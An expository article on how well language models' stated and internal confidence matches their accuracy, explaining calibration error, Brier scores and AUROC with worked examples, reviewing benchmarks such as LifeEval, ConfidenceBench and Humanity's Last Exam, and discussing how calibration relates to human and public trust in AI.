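# Calibration of language and vision-language models and public trust in AI

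## What calibration means and what is meant by trust

Calibration is the agreement between the confidence attached to answers and the share of those answers that are correct. The idea has a long history in weather forecasting. If a forecaster announces a 30% chance of rain on a hundred days, rain should fall on about thirty of them. Likewise, if a computer program answers a thousand questions and attaches 80% confidence to each answer, about 800 of the answers should be right.

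Many researchers connect calibration with trust. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, write that language models must be well calibrated to earn human trust. Whether better calibration would make people trust AI more is an empirical question, and the answer depends heavily on what trust means.

A language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, appends it to the text, and repeats until the answer is complete. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models. A vision-language model accepts images as well as text. In a common design, a second network turns the image into numerical vectors, which the language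 model processes together with the tokens of the user's question. The output is still text, so the model can describe a photograph or read a chart, but its answer can be fluent even when it has misread the chart.

### The definition

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration by a condition that in plain notation reads:

P(correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1

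The vertical bar means "given that", so if a model is calibrated, a proportion p of the answers it gives with confidence p are correct. A model is overconfident when its confidence is higher than the proportion of correct answers, and underconfident when its confidence is lower.

Calibration is a property of groups of answers, so a single mistake cannot violate it. *Mind the Confidence Gap* (Chhikara, 2025) describes a leading language model that was asked who won the 2010 IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award. It answered "Geoffrey Hinton" with 93% confidence, but the winner was Michio Sugeno. A perfectly calibrated model would still get seven of every hundred answers wrong at that confidence level, so showing that this model is overconfident requires looking at its other answers too.

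A model can be calibrated without being accurate. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) gives the example of a model that assigns 70% confidence to every answer and is right 70% of the time, which makes it perfectly calibrated. Accuracy and calibration can improve together, or one can improve while the other gets worse. Guo and colleagues compared two networks that sort small photographs into categories, a 5-layer network designed in 1998 and a 110-layer network designed in 2016. The newer network was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy, while the older network's confidence roughly matched its accuracy. Four years later, *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) reported that some newer families of image classifiers were both highly accurate and well calibrated, although overconfidence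 had for a while seemed to be a consequence of making networks bigger.

### One hundred answers

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and attaches one of three levels of confidence to each answer.

| Confidence | Answers | Correct | Share correct | Confidence minus share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 35 | 70% | +20 points |
| 70% | 30 | 18 | 60% | +10 points |
| 50% | 20 | 11 | 55% | −5 points |
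| All answers (mean 76%) | 100 | 64 | 64% | +12 points |

Overall the model is overconfident, with a mean confidence of 76% and an accuracy of 64%. A reliability diagram is the usual way to plot such results. It shows confidence on the horizontal axis and the share of correct answers on the vertical axis, with a diagonal line where the two are equal. This model has three points on the diagram, at 50%, 70% and 90% confidence. The first is slightly above the diagonal, which means mild underconfidence, the second is below it, and the third is far below it. Confidence rises by 40 percentage points from the first point to the last, but the share of correct answers rises by only 15, so the points form a much flatter line than the diagonal. Guo and colleagues warn that the diagram doesn't show how many answers each point represents. Here, the point at 90%, which is the farthest from the diagonal,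 represents half of the answers.

The expected calibration error, or ECE, puts the group sizes back in. It is the average gap between confidence and accuracy over groups of answers with similar confidence, weighted by group size:

ECE = 0.50 × 0.20 + 0.30 × 0.10 + 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.14

A perfect ECE is zero. The ECE here is larger than the overall gap of 0.12 because it ignores the sign of each gap, so the underconfident group does not offset any of the overconfidence elsewhere. For uses where poor calibration in one confidence range could do serious harm, Guo and colleagues also describe maximum calibration error, the largest single gap, which is 0.20 here.

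Real models score both better and worse than 0.14. Chhikara tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024 that is now old, on sets of factual questions. On SimpleQA, a deliberately hard set, it answered 35% of the questions correctly and had an ECE of 0.45. On the much easier TriviaQA, asked in the same way, it answered 90% correctly and had an ECE of 0.071, about a sixth as large. Gneiting and Raftery (2005) explain in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* that calibration is a joint property of the forecasts and the events they are about. A calibration figure therefore means very little without the name of the question set.

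Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that ECE depends on how the analyst groups the answers and that estimates of it are statistically biased. In the example, putting all 100 answers into one group lowers the ECE from 0.14 to 0.12, though the model hasn't changed. Chance also produces gaps between confidence and accuracy. With only 20 answers at the 50% level, getting 11 correct instead of 10 is no evidence of underconfidence, and a perfectly calibrated model that used these three levels on 100 questions would still have an ECE of about 0.05 on average. An ECE of 0.14 therefore probably reflects real miscalibration, but a difference between 0.05 and 0.07 on a test this small would be uninformative.

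### The Brier score and proper scoring rules

The Brier score is calculated answer by answer, without sorting answers into groups. A correct answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, and the score is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, so lower is better.

At 90% confidence, a correct answer has a squared error of (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and a wrong one has (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81. The squared errors of the 35 correct and 15 wrong answers at that level add up to 0.35 + 12.15 = 12.5. At 70%, the squared error is 0.09 for each of the 18 correct answers and 0.49 for each of the 12 wrong ones, which adds up to 7.5. At 50%, it is 0.25 for each of the 20 answers, right or wrong, which adds up to 5. The total for all 100 answers is 25, so the Brier score is 25 / 100 = 0.25.

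A model that gave 50% confidence to every answer would also score exactly 0.25. By this measure, using three levels of confidence was no better, because the confident errors cancelled out any benefit from the levels.

Why square the difference? The meteorologist Glenn Brier wanted a score that a forecaster could not "play". Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit his 1950 paper as the first to take up that problem. A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster who believes the probability is q can expect no better score from announcing some other number p. It is strictly proper if every other number gives a worse expected score. The Brier score is strictly proper, and the proof is short. If the true probability of being correct is q and the stated one is p, the expected cost is

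q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

Only the first term on the right depends on p, and it is zero only when p = q. For the 50 answers in the top group, q is 0.7. Setting p to 0.9 for these answers gives an average penalty of 0.25 per answer, while setting it to 0.7 would give 0.21.

A score based on the absolute difference between confidence and outcome, rather than its square, fails this test because it rewards exaggerated confidence. With q = 0.7, reporting a confidence of 0.7 gives an expected penalty of 0.42, while reporting complete certainty gives 0.30. ECE can be gamed in a different way. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense describe how assigning the overall accuracy as the confidence for every answer can push ECE toward zero.

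### Calibration without discrimination

Applying the trick to the 100 answers means replacing all three levels with 64%. The answers then form a single group, 64% of which are correct, so the ECE is exactly zero. The Brier score also improves, to 0.64 × 0.36 = 0.230. But the new level doesn't help anyone decide which answers to double-check, because it is the same for the 36 wrong answers and the 64 right ones.

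Discrimination is missing here. It is how well confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones, whatever the general level of confidence. Forecasters have the same problem. Gneiting and Raftery give the example of a forecast for the maximum temperature in Seattle on the 4th of July that rests only on the historical record for that date. Such forecasts are calibrated by construction, but they often lack what Gneiting and Raftery call sharpness, because they spread probability over many outcomes where a better forecast would concentrate it. They argue that a forecast should be as sharp as possible while staying calibrated.

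The usual measure of discrimination is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that a randomly drawn correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one. The AUROC is the share of such bets that win, with a tie counted as half a win. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means confidence separates correct from wrong answers perfectly.

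The original three levels give 64 × 36 = 2,304 possible pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. The correct answer has higher confidence in 897 of them: 35 × 21 = 735 pairs with the correct answer at 90% and the wrong one at 70% or 50%, and 18 × 9 = 162 with the correct answer at 70% and the wrong one at 50%. Both answers have the same confidence in 35 × 15 + 18 × 12 + 11 × 9 = 840 pairs, which count as half. The AUROC is therefore (897 + 420) / 2,304, or about 0.57, a little better than chance. If every answer has 64% confidence, all the pairs are ties and the AUROC is 0.5.

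A proper correction keeps the three groups but changes their confidence levels from 90% to 70%, 70% to 60%, and 50% to 55%, so that each level equals the share of correct answers in its group. No other relabelling of the three levels could do better on these answers.

| Confidence attached to the answers | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90, 70 and 50% (original) | 0.14 | 0.250 | 0.57 |
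| 64% for every answer | 0 | 0.230 | 0.50 |
| 70, 60 and 55% (corrected) | 0 | 0.227 | 0.57 |

The correction leaves the AUROC unchanged because the AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence values, which the correction preserves. A model can therefore discriminate well and be badly calibrated, or the reverse.

Waghmare and Ziegel describe a decomposition of the Brier score into a penalty for miscalibration, minus a credit for discrimination, plus a term for the uncertainty in the outcomes. For the original model, this gives 0.0235 − 0.0039 + 0.2304 = 0.25. The correction removes the miscalibration penalty and leaves the other two terms unchanged. The calibrated three-level model therefore beats a constant forecast of 64% only by the discrimination credit, 0.0039.

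Flagging errors requires discrimination, which calibration does not guarantee. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense argue for calibration by comparing two models that are both right 90% of the time, and prefer the one whose confidence flags the 10% of errors. But a model with that accuracy that attached 90% confidence to every answer would be perfectly calibrated and would flag none of its errors. A user who wants a warning before a mistake needs both properties, and a low ECE is evidence only of calibration.

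Users can seldom look up a model's calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public technical reports of nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The reports included results on dozens of benchmarks but no calibration figures.

### What "trust" refers to

The vocabulary for human trust is less settled. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) examined 65 papers and found "calibrated trust" in 16 of them, "appropriate reliance" in 8 and "warranted trust" in 6, often used as synonyms and often with conflicting definitions. Some authors define appropriate trust as a match between a system's perceived and actual performance, while others define it as the fraction of tasks on which people followed the model when it was right and overrode it when it was wrong. Because the second definition measures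 only decisions, a person could score well on it without feeling any trust.

*Trust in automation*, Lee and See's 2004 review in *Human Factors* of research on autopilots, industrial controllers and similar machines, treats trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. It defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Beliefs about the machine shape this attitude, which shapes the person's intention to use the machine, and the intention leads to use if circumstances allow. Often they don't, because an operator who trusts an automatic controller may have no time to switch it on, or may find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves. Reliance also depends on self-confidence, and operators who rate their own skill highly and trust the system little tend to keep manual control.

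Reliance on a language model is whether people accept, reject or check its answers. Self-reported trust is how far people say they trust a system, usually on a rating scale. It is the easiest thing to measure, but it can mislead. In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues argue that trust exists only where the user perceives some risk. Asking people whether they trust a model on a task with nothing at stake therefore measures neither their trust nor the model's trustworthiness.

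Trust is warranted when it matches how reliable the system is, and neither a rating nor a record of behaviour shows whether it does. Lee and See plot a person's trust against the system's capability and draw warranted trust as a diagonal, much like the one in a reliability diagram. Overtrust lies above the line and leads to misuse. They cite the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, who failed to intervene after the automated navigation system malfunctioned; the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. Distrust lies below the line and leads to disuse, as when operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

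Lee and See add two further properties. Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability, much as discrimination does for a model's confidence. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular function or moment rather than to the whole system. A person who thinks "this chatbot is right about two times in three" may be correct on average without knowing which answers to doubt. They could use confidence that varies from answer to answer to identify those answers, provided it discriminates between right and wrong ones.

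Jacovi and colleagues require more than a match between trust and trustworthiness. They consider trust warranted only if the model's trustworthiness causes it. If someone trusts a system because its interface looks polished, that trust may happen to fit the facts, since big budgets tend to buy both good interfaces and good models. It is still unwarranted, because it would survive if somebody quietly made the model worse. The concern is practical. Lee and See report an online survey of more than 1,400 people in which a website's credibility depended heavily on features such as a listed street address and photographs of the organisation. The causal definition also suggests an experiment in which researchers measure trust, change the model's actual quality, and measure trust again. The size of the change in trust indicates how much of it was warranted. A study that shows only that trust rose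 after a new confidence display was added does not meet this standard, because the display might raise trust in the same way as a polished interface.

Public trust, finally, is the level of trust in AI across a population, as representative surveys measure it. Survey respondents judge "AI" in general, including systems they have never used, whereas participants in experiments judge one system, and often only one answer.

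### Why lower trust can be the right result

Lee and See's design advice includes "Design for appropriate trust not greater trust". Jacovi and colleagues similarly say that if a model cannot do what people want of it, it is desirable for them to distrust it for that purpose.

Correcting the model's confidence in the 100 answers lowers the mean from 76% to 64%. Confidence drops from 90% to 70% for half of the answers and rises only for the 20 least confident ones, by five points. A reader who takes the numbers at face value should trust the corrected model less than the original, although its answers are the same and its confidence now matches its accuracy. Better calibration therefore lowers trust in an overconfident model, at least at first, and would raise it in an underconfident one.

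How far reliance should fall is a separate question, because it depends on how much harm an error would do and whether a check is worth the effort. Chu and Huang (2026) make this point in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, a study of how language models rely on imperfect partners, and it also applies to people. A reliable contribution may still deserve a check when errors have serious consequences, and checking an unreliable one is a waste if the result could not change the decision.

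Suppose a reader loses 10 units by acting on a wrong answer and 2 units by checking an answer, and that a check always finds the error. Accepting an answer unchecked is then better only if its chance of being right is above 80%. With the original confidence values, the reader accepts the 50 answers at 90% and checks the rest. Fifteen of the accepted answers are wrong, so the reader loses 150 units on those and 100 on the checks, for a total of 250. With the corrected values, no answer reaches 80%, so the reader checks all of them and loses 200. The reader relies on the model less and is better off. But if acting on a wrong answer lost the reader only 3 units, accepting unchecked would be better for any answer above about 33%. The reader would accept every answer before and after the correction, so better calibration would not change what the reader does.

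### From the model's confidence to public trust

If calibration affects public trust by way of people's use of AI, the effect has to travel along a chain:

internal confidence → stated confidence → the reader's belief → reliance → public trust

Internal confidence is computed from the model's token probabilities or internal activity. Stated confidence is what the model writes in its answer, as a number or in words such as "probably". Most users see only stated confidence, and the two can disagree, so better calibration of internal confidence may not improve what users see. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, compared several confidence signals on multiple-choice questions in seven languages. Token probabilities were the best calibrated and stated numbers the worst, with verbal phrases in between. However, Sanz-Guerrero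 and von der Wense cite work in which stated confidence was sometimes better calibrated than token probabilities in models trained to follow instructions.

The reader then has to turn the text into a belief. Steyvers and colleagues define "human confidence" as the probability that people assign to an answer being correct when they see only the model's words. They call the difference in calibration between human confidence and the model's internal confidence the calibration gap, and the difference in how well the two separate right answers from wrong ones the discrimination gap. Verbal expressions of confidence are imprecise enough to allow both gaps. Terranova and colleagues asked native speakers to give a lower and an upper bound for the confidence that each of 80 hedged answers conveyed. The average range was 47 to 69% among Italian annotators and 34 to 60% among Japanese ones. These figures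 are rough because each language had at most ten annotators, but they give reason to doubt that a phrase that conveys the right probability to one audience will do so for another.

How much readers rely on a system depends on what they believe about it, but also on how serious an error would be, how much effort checking takes, how confident they are in their own judgement, how much time they have, and their past experience. Lee and See report that trust in a machine tends to depend on its worst behaviour, and that people trust and use a machine less if it starts out unreliable, even after it improves. People who distrust a system stop using it, so they miss the evidence that would change their minds. If this also applies to chatbots, people may take a long time to change how they use one that is corrected after a run of confident mistakes.

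The last link, from individual reliance to public trust, has the weakest theoretical support. Lee and See summarise research on trust between people, which finds no reliable relationship between a person's general trust and their trust in a specific partner. Reputation and gossip shape trust before any direct contact, and people trust engineers as a group because of the education and regulation behind the profession, whatever the individual's skill. Trust also varies with national culture. In a survey of 1,136 Japanese and 501 American respondents, the Americans were more trusting of other people in general. None of this research concerned language models, but it suggests that many things besides the quality of a chatbot's confidence can affect survey answers about AI, and that even a large change in reliance in the laboratory may not appear in the polls.

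## Measuring how well a language model is calibrated

A calibration test needs a confidence value for every answer and a judgment of whether the answer was right. Testers can obtain the confidence value in at least five ways, which often give different values for the same answer. The choice of questions matters just as much, since a model can look overconfident on one set and underconfident on another.

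### Token probabilities

The most direct source of confidence is the probabilities the model computes as it writes. Multiple-choice questions make them easy to use, because the whole answer is one letter. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) took the probabilities of the answer letters at the point where the model answers, ignored all other tokens, and rescaled the results to add up to 1. If a model gives 0.60 to A, 0.20 to the other letters together and 0.20 to tokens that aren't answers, its confidence in A is 0.60 / 0.80 = 0.75.

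The method works only if the provider reveals the token probabilities, and many don't. Michael and colleagues could make this calculation for three of the eleven models in their study. On open-ended questions, token probabilities also mix uncertainty about the facts with uncertainty about the wording. A model may assign all its probability to answers that name Canberra as the capital of Australia, but split it between "Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra".

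Written reasoning causes a different problem. Once a model has written "therefore the answer should be C", the letter C is almost certain to follow, however bad the reasoning was. The probability then measures how well the last line fits the text before it. Michael and colleagues noticed this bias only while comparing token probabilities with stated confidence, and it limits what their comparison can show. They found similar calibration errors for the two methods, with stated confidence slightly better and token probabilities generally higher than stated confidence. Terranova and colleagues found token probabilities clearly better in their multilingual test, so neither method is always better.

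### Asking whether the answer is true

Another approach is to show the model a question with a proposed answer and ask whether the answer is true. The tester takes the probability of the token "True" as the model's confidence. Kadavath and colleagues introduced this method, called P(True), in 2022. It avoids the wording problem because the model's verdict is a single token however the answer is phrased, but it requires an extra query and still needs access to token probabilities.

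When a language model checks its own answers, its typical error is to approve a wrong one. The gap in knowledge that caused the mistake may also keep the model from noticing it on review. Michael and colleagues ran a related test that used numbers stated by the models instead of token probabilities. They gave the models question-and-answer pairs from HaluEval, a dataset in which about half of the answers are deliberate fabrications, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. The models tended to be overconfident, even though they should find it easier to catch errors in answers they didn't write.

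### Agreement between repeated samples

Testers can also ask the same question many times and count how often the model gives the same answer. If eight out of ten answers agree, the confidence is 80%. This method needs only the model's text, so it works with any chatbot.

With free text, somebody has to decide which answers agree. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues proposed in 2023, sorts the answers into groups with the same meaning and measures how widely they scatter:

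H = −Σ p ln p

Here p is the share of answers in each group. If seven of ten answers mean Canberra, two mean Sydney and one means Melbourne, the entropy is 0.80. It would be 0 if all ten agreed and 2.30 if all ten differed. Testers can use entropy directly to compute AUROC, but they must convert it to a probability before computing an ECE.

*How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?* (Han, Lee and colleagues, 2025) puts the computation needed for resampling on difficult reasoning tests at about 100 times the normal amount. Resampling also misses systematic errors. If a model has learned a common misconception, it will repeat it in all ten runs, and the method will indicate complete confidence.

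### Stated confidence

The easiest method is to ask the model to write a confidence number next to its answer. This works with every chatbot and measures the confidence a user would see, but the numbers tend to cluster together. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) collected ten responses per question from three small open models. They found that fewer than 5% of the confidence values were below 50%, and that values clustered at the high end even for wrong answers.

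Measured calibration also depends on the wording of the prompt. In April 2025, Han and colleagues gave simple maths problems to o3, then a new OpenAI model that writes out reasoning before it answers. It got 96.7% of them right but stated an average confidence of 84%, with a calibration error of 24 points. When they changed the prompt to request an explanation of the confidence score, the error fell to 9 points with almost no change in accuracy, although o3 never supplied the explanation. A tester who tries only one wording therefore cannot tell how much of the error comes from the model and how much from the prompt.

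### Probes, and the gap between internal and stated confidence

A probe is a small statistical model that predicts something from a network's activations, the numbers it computes internally. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, used probes on three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They had each model answer each question 50 times to estimate how likely it was to get the question right. They then fitted a linear formula to predict the share of correct answers from the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. In Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, the formula explained 55% of the variation in accuracy on test questions, although the prompt did not mention confidence.

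Probes require questions with known answers and access to the model's weights, which outsiders don't have for most commercial models. They can also learn features that predict accuracy only on the questions they were trained on, such as a topic the model knows badly.

Miao and Ungar fitted a second probe to predict the confidence that the model states when a prompt asks only for a rating, and it explained 85% of the variation. Each probe corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions agree, from 1 (the same) through 0 (perpendicular) to −1 (opposite). The similarity between the accuracy direction and the stated-confidence direction stayed below 0.04 in every layer.

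If stated confidence simply reflected the accuracy signal, the two directions should largely coincide. The result suggests that a model can contain useful information about its chances of being right without using it in the confidence number it writes. Improving stated confidence might therefore not require any new knowledge.

The angle is limited evidence because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are also nearly perpendicular. Perpendicular probes can also give correlated readings if the activations tend to vary along both directions together. The finding is evidence against a direct readout, but it doesn't show that stated confidence is unrelated to accuracy.

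Miao and Ungar computed the average difference in a model's activations between high and low stated confidence, and did the same for high and low accuracy. The similarity between these two directions reached +0.26 when the model only rated its confidence, but dropped as low as −0.63 when it solved the problem and rated its confidence in the same response. Most benchmarks ask for both at once, so they may measure stated confidence when it is least reliable. Asking for the rating in a separate query would be an easy way to check this.

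Even the internal measures disagree with each other. In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) scored the written reasoning of several open models in three ways. The first score combines token probabilities with the network's hidden states and carries some of the confidence in earlier steps into later ones. The second measures how sharply the probabilities peak on a few tokens, and the third measures agreement between repeated samples. The table shows results for two models on competition mathematics (AIME) and on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of very hard academic questions.

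| Model and questions | Accuracy | Hidden states | Token probabilities | Repeated samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B, AIME | 0.628 | 0.763 | 0.909 | 0.734 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B, HLE | 0.063 | 0.714 | 0.726 | 0.653 |
| QwQ-32B, AIME | 0.869 | 0.885 | 0.795 | 0.787 |
| QwQ-32B, HLE | 0.112 | 0.820 | 0.607 | 0.700 |

QwQ-32B's accuracy was 76 points lower on HLE than on AIME, while its three confidence scores were only 7 to 19 points lower. These scores rate individual steps of reasoning, and a model can score high on each step and still reach a wrong answer, so the gap between confidence and accuracy isn't strictly a calibration error. Gani and colleagues also compared each score with how decisive the model's wording was, and which model did better depended on the score. DeepSeek-R1-8B's wording matched its internal confidence better than QwQ-32B's did by the first two scores, but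 slightly worse by the third.

### Difficulty and the LifeEval study

Whether a model looks overconfident can depend on how hard the questions are. Michael and colleagues published a preregistered test of this in May 2026, meaning that they committed to their main analyses in advance. They asked eleven models to state their confidence on six sets of questions, including trivia, logic problems from law school admission tests, and reading comprehension. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on the logic problems, where their accuracy averaged 58.6%, but all except the smallest were underconfident on easy science questions and reading comprehension.

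Sets like these differ in much more than difficulty, so Michael and colleagues built a test called LifeEval in which little besides difficulty changes. The test gives a model a person's sex and an age the person has already reached. The model guesses the age at death and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The correct probability comes from United States life tables, so the test can compare the model's confidence with a known probability instead of a single chance outcome.

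For guesses within 1 year, the models stated 34.2% confidence on average, while the actual probability was 9.6%. For guesses within 20 years, they stated 80.5%, and the actual probability was 92.0%. Their confidence was higher for the wider range, but it rose less than the actual probability did. People show the same pattern, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect.

Models may be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones simply because their confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy, and so responds too weakly to changes in difficulty. An average gap between confidence and accuracy, such as 9 points, would then depend on the mix of questions as well as the models. Adding enough easy questions to the test could make the same models appear underconfident on average.

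The eleven models differed greatly in how weakly their confidence responded to difficulty. The last column below shows how many points overconfidence rises for each point of added difficulty. A value of 0 means that confidence fully tracks difficulty, and a value near 1 means that confidence hardly changes.

| Model on LifeEval | Mean confidence | Mean accuracy | ECE | Rise in overconfidence with difficulty |
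|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (reasoning) | 53.4% | 53.8% | 0.025 | 0.09 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (reasoning) | 49.8% | 54.0% | 0.063 | 0.33 |
| GPT-4o (chat) | 59.8% | 54.5% | 0.085 | 0.60 |
| Claude Haiku 3 (chat) | 79.8% | 53.0% | 0.267 | 1.00 |

These four models were almost equally accurate, so their ECEs differ almost entirely because of their confidence. Across the whole study, the five reasoning models had an average ECE of 0.037 on LifeEval, compared with 0.150 for the six chat models. The correlation between stated confidence and the actual probability was 0.94 for the reasoning models and 0.48 for the chat models.

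A correlation of 0.94 suggests that stated confidence can track accuracy. The models tested are far larger than those Miao and Ungar examined, which may partly explain why the results differ. LifeEval also makes difficulty easy to judge, because 1 year is plainly a harder target than 20, whereas a trivia question contains no such clue. In September 2026, Wang and colleagues found that confidence responded much less to difficulty in mathematics, even in a model trained with a penalty for miscalibration. Its accuracy fell by 39.1% between an easier and a harder set, while its mean confidence fell by only 9.7%.

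### ConfidenceBench

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, tested 15 commercial models with 200 multiple-choice questions, which they keep private so that the answers cannot leak into training data. The benchmark, published in July 2026, has 50 questions in each of four categories. Some require picturing a physical scene, such as where a marble ends up after somebody turns over a mug with a hole in it. Others call for precise arithmetic, or for a particular word from a well-known book. The last category consists of facts that a model has no way of knowing, like the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Each model answered every question three times, stating a probability with each answer.

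The main measure is the Brier score, where lower is better. Someone who guesses among four options and always states 25% confidence scores 0.1875 on average, which ffrench-Constant and colleagues use as their baseline.

| Tested in 2026 | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.103 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.103 |
| Human volunteer | 0.105 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning effort | 0.117 |
| GPT-5, high effort | 0.121 |
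| GPT-5, low effort | 0.141 |
| Random guessing at 25% confidence | 0.1875 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.367 |

Five of the 15 models did worse than the random-guessing baseline of 0.1875, but a score between 0.1875 and 0.25 doesn't show whether a model is well calibrated. A model that is right 60% of the time and states 60% for every answer is perfectly calibrated, yet it scores 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The random guesser does better only because its answers are so predictably wrong. A perfectly calibrated model can score above 0.25 only through bad luck, so the result for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite is strong evidence of miscalibration.

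The Brier score also rewards accuracy, which complicates the comparison with the volunteer. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got 82.7% of the answers right, so a constant confidence of 82.7% would have scored 0.143. Its actual confidence values improved on that by about 28%. The volunteer, who had one minute per question and could use the internet, got 70.5% right. A constant confidence of 70.5% would have scored 0.208, and the volunteer's actual confidence values halved that. By this measure, the volunteer was better than the model at telling right answers from wrong ones, though one person's result is weak evidence about people in general.

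Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest Brier score but was still underconfident in all four categories. On the unknowable questions, the better models typically stated 25% confidence, as they should if guessing, but were right far more often than that. The volunteer got 28% of these questions right, close to chance. The models may have exploited patterns in the wrong options, which one person wrote.

### Scoring choices that change the result

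ffrench-Constant and colleagues had to decide what to do when a model refuses to answer. They replaced each refusal with a random answer at 25% confidence, reasoning that leaving refusals out would flatter models that avoid hard questions. Most refusals came from OpenAI's models and Google's Gemini 2.5 family, on the questions about words in books, and most of those cited copyright. A model that declines to quote a novel thus receives the score of a model that doesn't know the text.

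Michael and colleagues, by contrast, left out 54 hedged responses, such as "maybe", and kept only questions to which every model gave a usable answer, which reduced the logic set from 230 questions to 86. Dropping the hedged responses probably removes some of the least confident answers and makes the models look a little more confident than they are.

The lowest confidence a model should state depends on the question format. A model with no knowledge of the answer should state 50% on a true-or-false question, 25% on a question with four options, and close to zero on an open question. A model that usually states 80% will therefore appear much worse calibrated on open questions than on true-or-false ones, even though its behaviour is the same.

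Adding one group can greatly change the ECE. Suppose a model gives 90% confidence for 100 answers and gets 95 of them right, and gives 100% confidence for another 100 and gets 90 right. With ten groups of equal width, the usual choice, all 200 answers fall into the top group. Mean confidence is 95%, accuracy is 92.5%, and the ECE is 0.025. Michael and colleagues put answers with 100% confidence in a separate group. The gaps are then 5 and 10 points, and the ECE is 0.075, three times as high.

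Finer groups hold fewer answers, though, so their measured accuracy varies more by chance. With 30 perfectly calibrated answers at 80% confidence, the share that are correct varies by about 14 percentage points in either direction (a 95% interval), and with 250 answers by about 5. ConfidenceBench has only 200 questions, and asking each one three times doesn't add new ones. The gap between 0.117 and 0.121 for two settings of GPT-5 is too small to interpret.

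Repeated runs show how consistently a model succeeds, which a single run cannot. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models in November 2026 on tasks that people find simple, grouped into families of four related prompts. The top five models got 96 to 98% right on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated runs and related prompts. A confidence of 97% may therefore be accurate for one attempt but badly misleading for someone who needs the same kind of task done correctly every time.

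### Long answers

All these tests use questions with one short answer. Real answers often contain many claims, so a single confidence value could refer to each claim or to the whole answer. If an answer makes ten independent claims, each with a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is about 60%. It is also unclear how to score an answer with eight true claims and two false ones when the calculation counts each answer as 1 or 0.

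The natural remedy is to split the text into claims and score each one, but the result then depends on how the tester splits the text and who checks the claims. Claims also depend on each other, so one early error can make everything after it wrong. Gani and colleagues met the same difficulties with written reasoning, where the boundaries between steps are unclear and some steps matter much more than others. To measure agreement at each step, they kept the preceding text fixed, generated ten continuations of up to 200 tokens, and had a judge decide which ones were consistent with the original step. They limited this to 20 steps per response, but one response can still require 40,000 tokens of extra text.

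### Results on Humanity's Last Exam

The calibration figures that cover the most recent models come from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI created. It has 2,500 questions, about a quarter of them multiple-choice, and each model states a confidence between 0 and 100% with its answer. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard reports root-mean-square calibration error, the square root of the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy. This measure gives large gaps more weight than expected calibration error (ECE) does, so the two aren't interchangeable.

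The table's August 2025 figures come from an older copy of Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard. The May 2026 figures come from Wikipedia's *Humanity's Last Exam* article, and the February 2026 figures come from an earlier version of that article. Both versions cite Scale AI.

| Date | Model | Accuracy | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August 2025 | Highest accuracy | 25.3% | 50 |
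| 18 February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.4% | 46 |
| 18 February 2026 | GPT-5 Pro | 31.6% | 49 |
| 1 May 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4% | 51 |
| 1 May 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3% | 38 |
| 1 May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2% | 47 |
| Early December 2026 | Highest accuracy | 54.8% | 39 |
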